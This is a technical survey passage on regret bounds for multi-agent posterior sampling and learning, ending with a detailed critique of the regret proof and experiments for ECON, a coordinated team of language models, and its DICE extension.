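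Even so, the regret bound may depend on N through its assumed constants. The proof assumes an upper bound on the equilibrium cost and multiplies it by the number of episodes. If a player's cost also includes every other player's distance from a preferred position, as in the paper's experiments, the player's equilibrium cost grows roughly in proportion to N. Most of this cost cancels in the regret itself, because it appears in both the actual cost and the benchmark, but it does not cancel in the proof.

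The sum of regret over players still grows with the number of players. If each player's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T\log T}$, the total for N players is at most $NC\sqrt{T\log T}$. Each player also learns the same matrix from its own data.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the control for any matrix the prior allows stabilizes the state under any other matrix it allows. This excludes cases where a wrong draw makes the state grow exponentially. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the true A is 2 but a player draws 0. The player's control pulls the state towards the target with a strength of only √2 (about 1.41), while the drift pushes it away with a strength of 2, so the state grows exponentially until the player draws again.

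Posterior sampling by all players is also provably a Nash equilibrium in terms of long-run average cost, under one further condition on the equilibrium controls. This guarantee is limited because a long-run average ignores any loss that grows more slowly than T. For example, a player could waste the first million units of time and still have the same long-run average cost.

### Experiments with ten players

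Cohen and colleagues simulated ten players with two-dimensional states and slightly different costs and noise. They tracked one player's regret in up to 100 runs of 250 time units and in ten runs of 1,000 units. The regret divided by $\sqrt{T\log T}$ stayed bounded in both sets of runs.

Certainty equivalence, which applies the best control for the current average estimate of A, had slightly lower regret than posterior sampling at the start but higher regret later. A method that ignored all observations did much worse than either. In tests with 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, regret grew roughly in proportion to the dimension d. It remained sublinear when the prior was Gaussian, exponential, beta or a t-distribution.

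These experiments used the same A in every run instead of drawing it from the prior, so they did not measure Bayesian regret. The baseline prior gave each entry of A a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the true diagonal entries were −0.5, five standard deviations away. The results therefore show that the method can recover from a poor prior in this game. All the reported experiments used ten players, so they do not test whether regret is independent of N.

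### Teams with a few types of agents

*Thompson sampling for linear quadratic mean-field teams* (Gagrani, Sudhakara and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a cooperative problem, did vary the number of agents. One operator observes and controls every agent in a team with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The agents belong to M types, and agents of the same type follow the same rules. For example, the agents could be rooms in an office building with M floors, with each floor as a type. An agent's next state depends on its own state and control and on the average state and control of each type.

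An algorithm that ignores this structure treats n agents of each type as one system with nM times as many dimensions. Its regret bound grows as $(nM)^{1.5}\sqrt T$, so the bound is 1,000 times larger with 100 agents per type than with one. Gagrani and colleagues reduce the bound to $M^{1.5}\sqrt T$ for any n.

The algorithm splits each agent's state into the average for its type and the agent's deviation from that average. The two parts evolve separately, so the operator can learn and control them separately. With three types, 100 agents of each type, and one-dimensional states and controls, an unstructured model has 180,000 unknown coefficients. The split model has 18 for the averages and six for the deviations. To learn about deviations, the algorithm needs data from only one agent of each type at a time, and it picks the one whose data should be most informative.

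Common noise, such as weather that affects the whole building, changes how regret grows with the number of types, M. Without common noise, the agents' private noise mostly cancels in the averages when n is large, and the remaining regret comes from M separate problems and grows as M. With common noise, the averages stay noisy and the bound grows as $M^{1.5}$. For nine types, these factors are 9 and 27.

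In simulations with one type of agent, 500 runs and 5,000 rounds, regret fell as the number of agents n increased, while the unstructured algorithm's regret rose. However, this model averages cost over the agents of each type, so the agents' total regret would still grow in proportion to n.

### Sparse interactions

Learning with many types of agents can still be manageable if each agent interacts with only a few others. In a wind farm, for instance, a turbine slows the wind for the turbines just behind it but has little effect on distant ones. *Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling for Bandit Applications with Sparse Neighbourhood Structures* (Verstraeten, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2019) studies teams whose reward is a sum of local rewards, each depending on a small group of agents. The learner knows the groups and observes every local reward.

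Their algorithm, MATS, samples a mean reward for each combination of actions within each group. It then finds the joint action with the highest total by eliminating agents one at a time, after working out each agent's best reply to its neighbors. With ρ groups of at most g agents and k actions per agent, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\rho\sqrt{\sigma^2 k^g T\log(\rho k^g T)},$$

where σ measures the noise in the local rewards. The exponent is the size of the largest group instead of the number of agents.

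Suppose ten agents with four actions each stand in a line, and each neighboring pair produces a local reward. The nine pairs have 16 action combinations each, or 144 in total, compared with 1,048,576 joint actions for all ten agents. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and each pair contributes an equal share of it, the explicit bound over 10,000 rounds is about 6,025. For 100 agents it is about 6,515. The bound rises slowly because each pair's share of the total shrinks as the line gets longer. If each local reward could instead range from 0 to 1, the bound would grow roughly in proportion to the number of pairs.

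The code game's reward depends on all the digits together, so the only group contains every player, and $k^g$ is again $4^N$.

Verstraeten and colleagues compared MATS with MAUCE, an algorithm that uses upper confidence bounds and the same groups. In a problem where two actions had to alternate along a line of agents, MATS found the best joint action within a few rounds, while MAUCE was still making many mistakes after 10,000. MATS also did better in a simulated wind farm with 11 turbines, where some turbines had to turn slightly away from the wind to help those behind them. As in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the problems were fixed, so the regret is not an average over the prior. *Finite-Time Frequentist Regret Bounds of Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling on Sparse Hypergraphs*, by Jin, Hsu and colleagues, notes that the bound for MATS was only Bayesian and seeks to bound its regret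 in each environment.

### Learners that pool their data

More agents can also reduce regret. *Society of Agents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) considers N agents that act in separate copies of the same unknown MDP. One agent's actions do not affect another's rewards, so this is not a game. At the end of each episode the agents pool their data, and each then runs PSRL with its own draw from the common posterior.

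If each agent acts for T steps, the group collects NT steps of data. A single learner's regret over NT steps would be of order √(NT), and Chen and colleagues prove that the group's total Bayesian regret has the same rate. The regret per agent is therefore of order

$$HS\sqrt{\frac{AT}{N}}.$$

With 100 agents, the regret bound for each agent is a tenth of the bound for one agent acting alone, and the total is ten times as large as that single-agent bound. For play without episodes, the bound on total regret is of order $DS\sqrt{ATN}$, where $D$ is the diameter.

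Posterior sampling suits this problem because agents with the same data draw different samples from the posterior. If they instead computed upper confidence bounds from that data, they would all choose the same policy and explore the same actions.

The gain from pooling has a limit, because all the agents have to act before any of them has data. In the earlier example, the known arm pays 0.5 and the unknown arm pays either 0.9 or 0.1. In the first round, each agent tries the unknown arm with probability 1/2 and has an expected regret of 0.2. The whole group learns which arm is better once any agent tries the unknown one. The total regret of $N$ agents over a long run is $0.2N/(1-2^{-N})$. Regret per agent falls from 0.4 with one agent to about 0.2002 with ten, but never below 0.2.

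The episodic theorem limits N to order $S^2AT$, up to a logarithmic factor. At N = $S^2AT$, the bound for each agent equals H, the most an agent can lose in one episode. In *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), acting in parallel also adds a factor of √N to the finite-time bound, because the agents may repeat the same mistake N times before the next update. This factor disappears in the long run.

The benefit of pooling data also depends on how much the agents can send and store. In *Distributed Thompson sampling under constrained communication* (2024), agents share data only with their neighbors in a network, and the regret bound is lower when the network is better connected. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) saves memory by keeping only the previous episode's data. Its worst-case bound on the total regret of N agents still grows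 as √N, but the bound now grows linearly with the number of episodes, so it no longer shows that the agents keep improving.

### Comparing the bounds

The table leaves out logarithmic factors in the number of agents.

| Result | Benchmark | What a learner sees | Growth with time | Growth with agents | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning (Jin and colleagues) | Coarse correlated equilibrium | State, own actions and rewards | Error ε after order 1/ε² episodes | None beyond the largest action set | Worst-case |
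| Tian and colleagues | Value against all others combined | State, own actions and rewards | $K^{2/3}$ | None | Worst-case |
| Cohen and colleagues | Own equilibrium cost, with others at equilibrium | Own state | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | None per player, if the constants are fixed | Bayesian |
| Gagrani and colleagues | Best policy for the team | All states and controls | √T, up to logarithms | $M^{1.5}$ in the number of types | Bayesian |
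| Verstraeten and colleagues | Best joint action | All actions and local rewards | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ | $\rho\sqrt{k^g}$, for a fixed noise level σ | Bayesian |
| Chen and colleagues | Optimal policy in each agent's own MDP | Data from all agents | √T, up to logarithms | 1/√N per agent, √N in total | Bayesian |

Some of these bounds are for one player or an average agent, and others are for a whole team. To compare them, suppose the number of agents rises from 10 to 1,000 and regret is summed over all of them. The bound of Cohen and colleagues grows 100-fold if its constants stay the same, as does that of Gagrani and colleagues if the number of types is fixed. For a line of agents whose local rewards each lie between 0 and 1, the bound for MATS over 10,000 rounds grows about 128-fold. The bound for agents that pool their data grows only tenfold, although the reward available to them grows 100-fold.

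## A claimed bound for teams of language models

Xie and colleagues claim a regret bound for ECON (Efficient Coordination via Nash Equilibrium), a team of language models that they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They state that the team's total regret is of order

$$\frac{N\sqrt{T}}{1-\gamma},$$

where N is the number of models. They also claim that regret grows linearly with T in teams whose models debate each other. Neither claim follows from its proof, and several of the steps fail in games small enough to check by hand.

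### How ECON works

The standard version of ECON has one coordinator model and three execution models. For each problem, the coordinator writes a short strategy and an answer format. Each execution model answers without seeing the others' answers, and the coordinator combines the three answers into a final one. If the problem asks for the cost of three $12 pizzas with a 20% tip, the strategy is to calculate the subtotal, work out 20% of it, and add the two, and the execution models do the arithmetic. The coordinator has to keep its strategy to about 50 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and ECON regenerates any strategy longer than 70 tokens.

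Training leaves the language models unchanged and adjusts small networks with about 1.7 million parameters, or 2.5 million for the largest models. Each execution model has a belief network, which converts the model's history into a list of numbers and then into two settings. The first is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The paper describes the second in one place as a repetition penalty and in another as a limit on which words the model may sample.

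These two settings are the model's action in the game. In an equilibrium, no model could raise its expected reward by changing its own settings, though a different way of reasoning might still raise it. The prompt also includes an instruction for each execution model to predict the others' answers and respond as in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but the proof does not use this instruction.

In most of the experiments, 40% of a model's reward initially depends on how similar its answer is to the coordinator's final answer, 40% on a task score, and 20% on its contribution to the group. Three models that agree on a wrong answer can therefore earn the similarity reward. Training also adjusts these weights, so the rewards change while the models learn, but the definition of regret assumes fixed rewards.

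### What the proof leaves out

The regret formula includes no prior over games. This would not matter if the bound held in every game with the same constants, but it fails in some.

The models' beliefs do not affect the bound either. Xie and colleagues assume approximate posterior alignment and information regularity but use neither in their regret proof. The bound does not include ε, the permitted belief error, even though a constant error can cause linear regret.

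### From values to errors

The proof starts with the performance difference lemma, a standard result. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be a player's expected discounted reward when the players take joint action a in state s and then follow π. For two joint policies π and π′, the lemma is

$$V^{\pi'}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_{\pi'}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}Q^{\pi}(x,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}Q^{\pi}(x,a)\right],$$

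where $d_{\pi'}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that π′ visits from s. The lemma is correct, but the regret proof evaluates the difference only at the learner's current state, ignoring the other states that the equilibrium policy would visit.

For example, suppose a corridor leads to a workshop. The only action in the corridor is walking to the workshop, which earns 0. In the workshop, working earns 1 per round and resting earns 0. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 9 from the corridor, and a policy of resting has a value of 0. The lemma gives the correct difference, because the best policy spends 0.9 of its discounted time in the workshop, where working earns 1 more than resting, and 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The version in the regret proof gives a difference of 0, because it compares actions only in the corridor, which has only one action.

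The proof then splits the difference into three terms. Let $a^{\star}$ be the equilibrium's joint action, $a_t$ the joint action that the players take, and $Q^{\star}$ the value of an action when everyone follows the equilibrium afterwards. Leaving out the state,

$$Q^{\pi_t}(a^{\star})-Q^{\pi_t}(a_t)=\underbrace{Q^{\pi_t}(a^{\star})-Q^{\star}(a^{\star})}_{E_1}+\underbrace{Q^{\star}(a^{\star})-Q^{\star}(a_t)}_{\Delta}+\underbrace{Q^{\star}(a_t)-Q^{\pi_t}(a_t)}_{E_2}.$$

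Xie and colleagues bound $E_1$ and $E_2$ by the learner's estimation error, $|Q_t - Q^{\star}|$, where $Q_t$ is its current estimate. But $E_1$ and $E_2$ compare the current policy with the equilibrium, and an accurate estimate does not guarantee a good policy.

Suppose a learner is already in the workshop and estimates the value of both actions perfectly, so its estimation error is zero, but it still flips a coin to choose between them. Working is worth 10 if the learner follows the best policy afterwards, but only 5.5 if it keeps flipping coins. So $E_1$ is −4.5 and $E_2$ is 4.5. They cancel here because both actions lead to the same state, but they don't always cancel.

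The argument is also circular. $E_2$ is γ times the expected gap between the equilibrium value and the current policy's value at the next state, and regret is the sum of these same gaps. Assuming that $E_2$ shrinks as 1/√t therefore assumes much of what the proof is meant to show.

A version of this step is valid for a single learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the learner's policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in value. ECON's proof instead updates the policy by a separate rule.

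### The step size

The proof next claims that the estimation error is at most $C_1/\sqrt{t}$ on average after t updates. Each update moves the estimate towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the next state, by a fraction

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_0}{\sqrt t}.$$

The lemma also assumes the Robbins–Monro conditions, which require the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. But the squares are $\eta_0^2/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so no learner can meet all the lemma's conditions.

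Dropping the Robbins–Monro conditions does not rescue the lemma. Take one state, one action and γ = 0, so the learner only has to estimate an average reward. Each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of σ = 1/2. If $v_t$ is the variance of the estimate, then

$$v_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)^2v_t+\eta_t^2\sigma^2.$$

When the steps are small, the old errors fade at about the rate that new noise arrives, and $v_t$ is close to $\eta_t\sigma^2/2$. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore about

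$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta_0}{2}}\;t^{-1/4}.$$

The average absolute error falls at the same rate, $t^{-1/4}$ instead of $t^{-1/2}$. With $\eta_0 = 1$, the typical errors are:

| Updates | Error with step size 1/√t | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.011 | 0.0005 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0035 | 0.00005 |

The proof handles noise incorrectly. It removes the noise term because its average is zero, and adds only $\eta_t^2\sigma^2$ to the expected error in each step. That would be correct for the squared error, but the proof applies it to the absolute error. For example, if the estimate is exactly right and the step size is 0.01, the next reward moves the estimate up or down by 0.005, but the proof's bound on the average error is only 0.000025.

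This example refutes the lemma but does not show high regret, since a learner with only one action has no regret. Errors of order $t^{-1/4}$ add up to order $T^{3/4}$. Even if every other step were valid, this argument would therefore give a regret bound of order $T^{3/4}$. With a constant of 1, the errors add up to about 1,333 over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 200 for errors of $1/\sqrt{t}$.

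A step size of 1/t would turn the estimate into a plain average in this example. However, it converges very slowly with γ = 0.99, the value used in ECON's experiments. If all rewards are zero but the first estimate is wrong, the error falls only as $t^{-0.01}$, so halving it takes about $2^{100}$ updates. A step size of about 1/((1−γ)t), capped at 1, would give errors of order 1/√t in a game with one state and one action.

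With several actions, the learner also has to try each one. Under the lemma, the error after t updates is the same for every state and action, but an estimate changes only when the learner visits that state and takes that action. A valid proof would have to ensure enough exploration and include the reward lost to exploration in the regret.

The lemma's constant, $C_1$, also makes the final bound larger than the published one. $C_1$ is proportional to 1/(1−γ), and the proof later multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ), so the bound would be of order N√T/(1−γ)² even if every step were correct. For γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the published rate.

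### The policy step

According to a second lemma, the remaining term, Δ, is at most $C_2/\sqrt{t}$. The proof uses a result for gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a policy in the direction that increases its expected reward J. Under suitable conditions, the total loss over t steps is of order √t, so the average loss is of order 1/√t. The proof then assumes that the latest policy is at least as good as the average.

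The latest policy's loss can be larger than the average loss. If 99 policies lose nothing and the hundredth loses 1, the average loss is only 0.01. Assuming otherwise is an error, but it would be easy to repair, because regret is the sum of the losses and bounding it doesn't require a separate bound on the latest one.

A bigger problem is that the lemma and the gradient ascent result depend on different conditions. The lemma's constant $C_2$ is proportional to L, which limits how quickly the gradient changes as the policy changes. The gradient ascent result requires a limit on the size of the gradient. In a bandit, J is a weighted average of the arms' mean rewards, so its gradient is constant and L is zero. The lemma would then give $C_2 = 0$, meaning that the policy is optimal from the first round.

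Gradient ascent also needs J to be concave, so that every uphill path leads towards the best policy. The lemma assumes only that the set of policies is convex. In the earlier coordination game, both players get 2 if they choose A, 1 if they choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If they choose A with probabilities p and q, each player's expected reward is

$$J=2pq+(1-p)(1-q),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=3q-1.$$

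This function is not concave. If both players start with a 0.3 probability of choosing A, the derivative is −0.1, so both become less likely to choose A. With $\eta_0 = 0.1$, they stop choosing it after 23 steps. From then on, each player earns 1 per round instead of 2. Their total regret against the better equilibrium is about 20,000 over 10,000 rounds, and it keeps growing linearly.

The players know the rewards and compute the gradient exactly, and the game meets the lemma's stated conditions. It is also fully cooperative, like the games for which Xie and colleagues claim sublinear regret. If the benchmark had been the equilibrium in which both players choose B, regret would have stopped growing once they reached it. So a proof that training converges to some equilibrium would not be enough to establish sublinear regret.

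### Where the number of models enters

The last step of the proof sums $1/\sqrt{t}$ over the $T$ rounds to bound each player's regret by $2C\sqrt{T}/(1-\gamma)$, with $C = 2C_1 + C_2$, and then multiplies by $N$. One intermediate inequality is reversed, since for $T = 1$ it would require 1 to be at most 0.83, but the sum is still at most $2\sqrt{T}$.

The factor of N comes only from this addition. The bound grows in proportion to N only if C does not depend on the number of players. But adding players increases the number of joint actions, and the proof includes no count of how many of these the team has to try.

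The earlier code game, in which each failed attempt gives every player a loss of 1, shows how large C may have to be. With ten players and 1,048,576 equally likely codes, even the best search fails an average of about 393,216 times in the first 524,288 rounds. With γ = 0, the claimed bound per player is about 1,448C, so C must be at least 272. For five players, the same calculation over 512 rounds requires C to be at least 8.5. The required C doubles with each additional player, so the bound grows exponentially with N.

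### The comparison with debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Xie and colleagues model this as a game in which the players' rewards add up to a constant and no equilibrium exists without randomization. They claim a lower bound of order NT/(1−γ) on total regret.

This is impossible because total regret in a constant-sum game is zero, however well the players debate. One player can have linear regret only if the others' combined regret is negative and equally large.

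Matching pennies shows the error in the proof. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. This is the equilibrium, so neither player has any regret. The proof, however, compares each action with the best reply to the action the opponent has just drawn. A player who could see the opponent's choice first would win every round, while these players each win half the time, so the proof's measure is 0.5 per round, or 5,000 for each player over 10,000 rounds.

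The lemma also assumes that the players use no-regret learning, meaning their external regret is sublinear. In a two-player constant-sum game with one state, regret against the equilibrium value is no larger than external regret, so this assumption rules out the linear regret that the proof claims for each player.

The paper's introduction instead states the debate result as an upper bound of order $\delta_{\max}T/(1-\gamma)$. A linear upper bound does not distinguish debate from ECON, because any algorithm with bounded rewards has at most linear regret.

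The constant-sum assumption also does not fit the debates in the experiments. When models try to solve a mathematics problem together, they can all be right or all be wrong, so the number of correct answers varies.

### The 2025 experiments

Xie and colleagues tested ECON on four sets of math problems (GSM8K, GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MATH), StrategyQA for commonsense reasoning, and TravelPlanner for planning trips under constraints. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on three of the sets. Self-consistency samples 64 answers from one model and picks the most common one.

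| Problems | Method | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | ECON | 81.5% | 1,630 |
| MATH | Three-round debate | 71.6% | 2,155 |
| MATH | Self-consistency | 67.4% | 11,917 |
| GSM8K | ECON | 92.7% | 1,132 |
| GSM8K | Three-round debate | 86.3% | 1,392 |
| GSM8K | Self-consistency | 89.6% | 9,574 |
| GSM-Hard | ECON | 51.4% | 1,519 |
| GSM-Hard | Three-round debate | 42.0% | 3,031 |
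| GSM-Hard | Self-consistency | 39.8% | 16,725 |

Across these three sets and three models, ECON used 12% to 50% fewer tokens than debate, with a reported average saving of 21.4%. On TravelPlanner's test set, where the models also had to gather the information they needed, GPT-4 Turbo produced fully valid plans for 9.3% of requests with ECON and 3.7% with debate.

The summary figures are less consistent. The abstract gives an average improvement of 11.2% over other multi-model methods on six benchmarks. In the main text, 11.2% is the improvement over Tree of Thoughts, a single-model search method, on the five reasoning benchmarks. The improvement over rStar, which the paper classes as a multi-model method, is 6.4%.

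With one coordinator, adding execution models helped only up to four, after which performance changed little or fell. A larger version with nine execution models, three coordinators and a central model did 18.1% better than the standard team, but used 13 models instead of four.

These results measure accuracy, not regret. ECON solved 81.5% of the MATH problems, but nobody knows what accuracy the team would reach at an equilibrium of the same game. The shortfall in accuracy would be zero if that figure were 81.5%, and 8.5 percentage points if it were 90%. Regret also counts losses during training, and it uses the full reward, which includes similarity to the coordinator's answer.

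The experiments do not show that the team reached an equilibrium either. Training stops when the final output and the loss are stable and the average reward is high enough. A test for equilibrium would check whether any model could increase its reward by changing its own settings while the others' stayed fixed. The paper attributes the weaker results of mixed teams to the difficulty of reaching equilibrium, but a team of three different small models scored 74.2% on MATH, against 67.7% for three copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

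### The 2026 extension

As of January 2026, the proceedings page for the paper by Xie and colleagues showed no correction. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, an extended version of the paper, make the √T bound conditional. Let $\pi^k$ be the joint policy at learning step k. If its average distance from one fixed equilibrium is at most $C_\Delta k^{-1/2}$, regret is of order

$$\frac{N\sqrt T}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

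The convergence rate is now an assumption, and the second factor of 1/(1−γ) appears in the result.

The extension also proves that regret can be linear when a game has several equilibria and the learners keep returning to a worse one. It presents this as a limitation of ECON's objective and does not identify an error in the 2025 proof. In a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, regret was roughly linear for learners whose target was an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It was also roughly linear for debating models, whose loss settled at about 0.14 per learning step.

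The proposed solution, DICE, rewards each model for keeping some randomness in its choices, so each model chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. Here α is a temperature for choosing actions, distinct from the text-sampling temperature. If the lowest α exceeds a measure of how strongly the models affect one another, there is only one equilibrium in which all the models choose this way. Under further smoothness conditions, exact updates shrink the distance to this equilibrium geometrically, so total regret against it stays bounded however long the models learn.

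The benchmark in that result is the randomized equilibrium, in which players may earn less than in an equilibrium of the original game. In the paper's example, two players get 1 each if they both choose L, 0.7 if they both choose R, and nothing otherwise. The randomized equilibrium becomes unique when α exceeds about 0.26. At that temperature, each player chooses L about 97% of the time and earns about 0.95 per round. Compared with always choosing L together, each player loses about 500 over 10,000 rounds, and the loss grows linearly with the number of rounds.

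Randomization can also select the worse equilibrium. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 3. With α = 0.3, in the only randomized equilibrium both hunt hare almost all the time. Each gets about 1 less per round than if both hunted stag, even though regret against the randomized equilibrium is zero.

Xie and colleagues checked the uniqueness condition directly only in Hanabi, because the calculation takes too much computing for their larger tests. They report that α exceeded the required level by 0.074. But the lowest α in their default settings is 0.01, which could not exceed a nonnegative threshold by that much unless this test used different settings. For TravelPlanner with GPT-4, the paper lists the same four final pass rates for DICE as the 2025 paper does for ECON, so these figures are no evidence that the new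 method improved planning.

The extension again claims that debate leads to linear regret, now assuming that the players keep randomizing and that their actions differ in value. As stated in the main text, these conditions also hold in matching pennies, where total regret is zero.

### What a valid bound would need

A Bayesian bound for a team of language models needs a prior over games and a rule that selects one equilibrium in each game. The proof would have to bound the value of the policies the models use, including at states the equilibrium would reach, and include the loss from exploration. It would also have to show how the constants depend on the numbers of states, joint actions and models. If beliefs are only approximately correct, the bound needs a term for the resulting loss, and that loss must shrink over time.

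Existing results provide a bound for a simpler team. Suppose each problem is a separate round, all the models share one reward between 0 and 1, and each model chooses among 25 combinations of settings. Suppose also that a single learner controls all the settings and uses posterior sampling with the correct prior. Three models have 15,625 joint combinations of settings. If the learner treats each one as a separate arm, the information bound is uninformative for about the first 75,000 problems. With nine models, it is uninformative for about the first 55 trillion problems.

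The bound is much smaller if each model's settings add a separate amount to the expected reward. The problem is then a linear bandit with 25N features, so the information ratio is at most 25N/2. The entropy of the best joint setting is at most N log 25, which gives

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{25N}{2}\cdot N\log 25\cdot T}\approx 6.3\,N\sqrt T.$$

For three models and 10,000 problems, the bound is about 1,900, or 0.19 per problem. This is a valid bound of order N√T on the loss in shared reward. Counting that loss once for each model, as the ECON bound does, would add another factor of N. ECON does not meet the additive condition, because each model's reward depends on a final answer that all the models influence.
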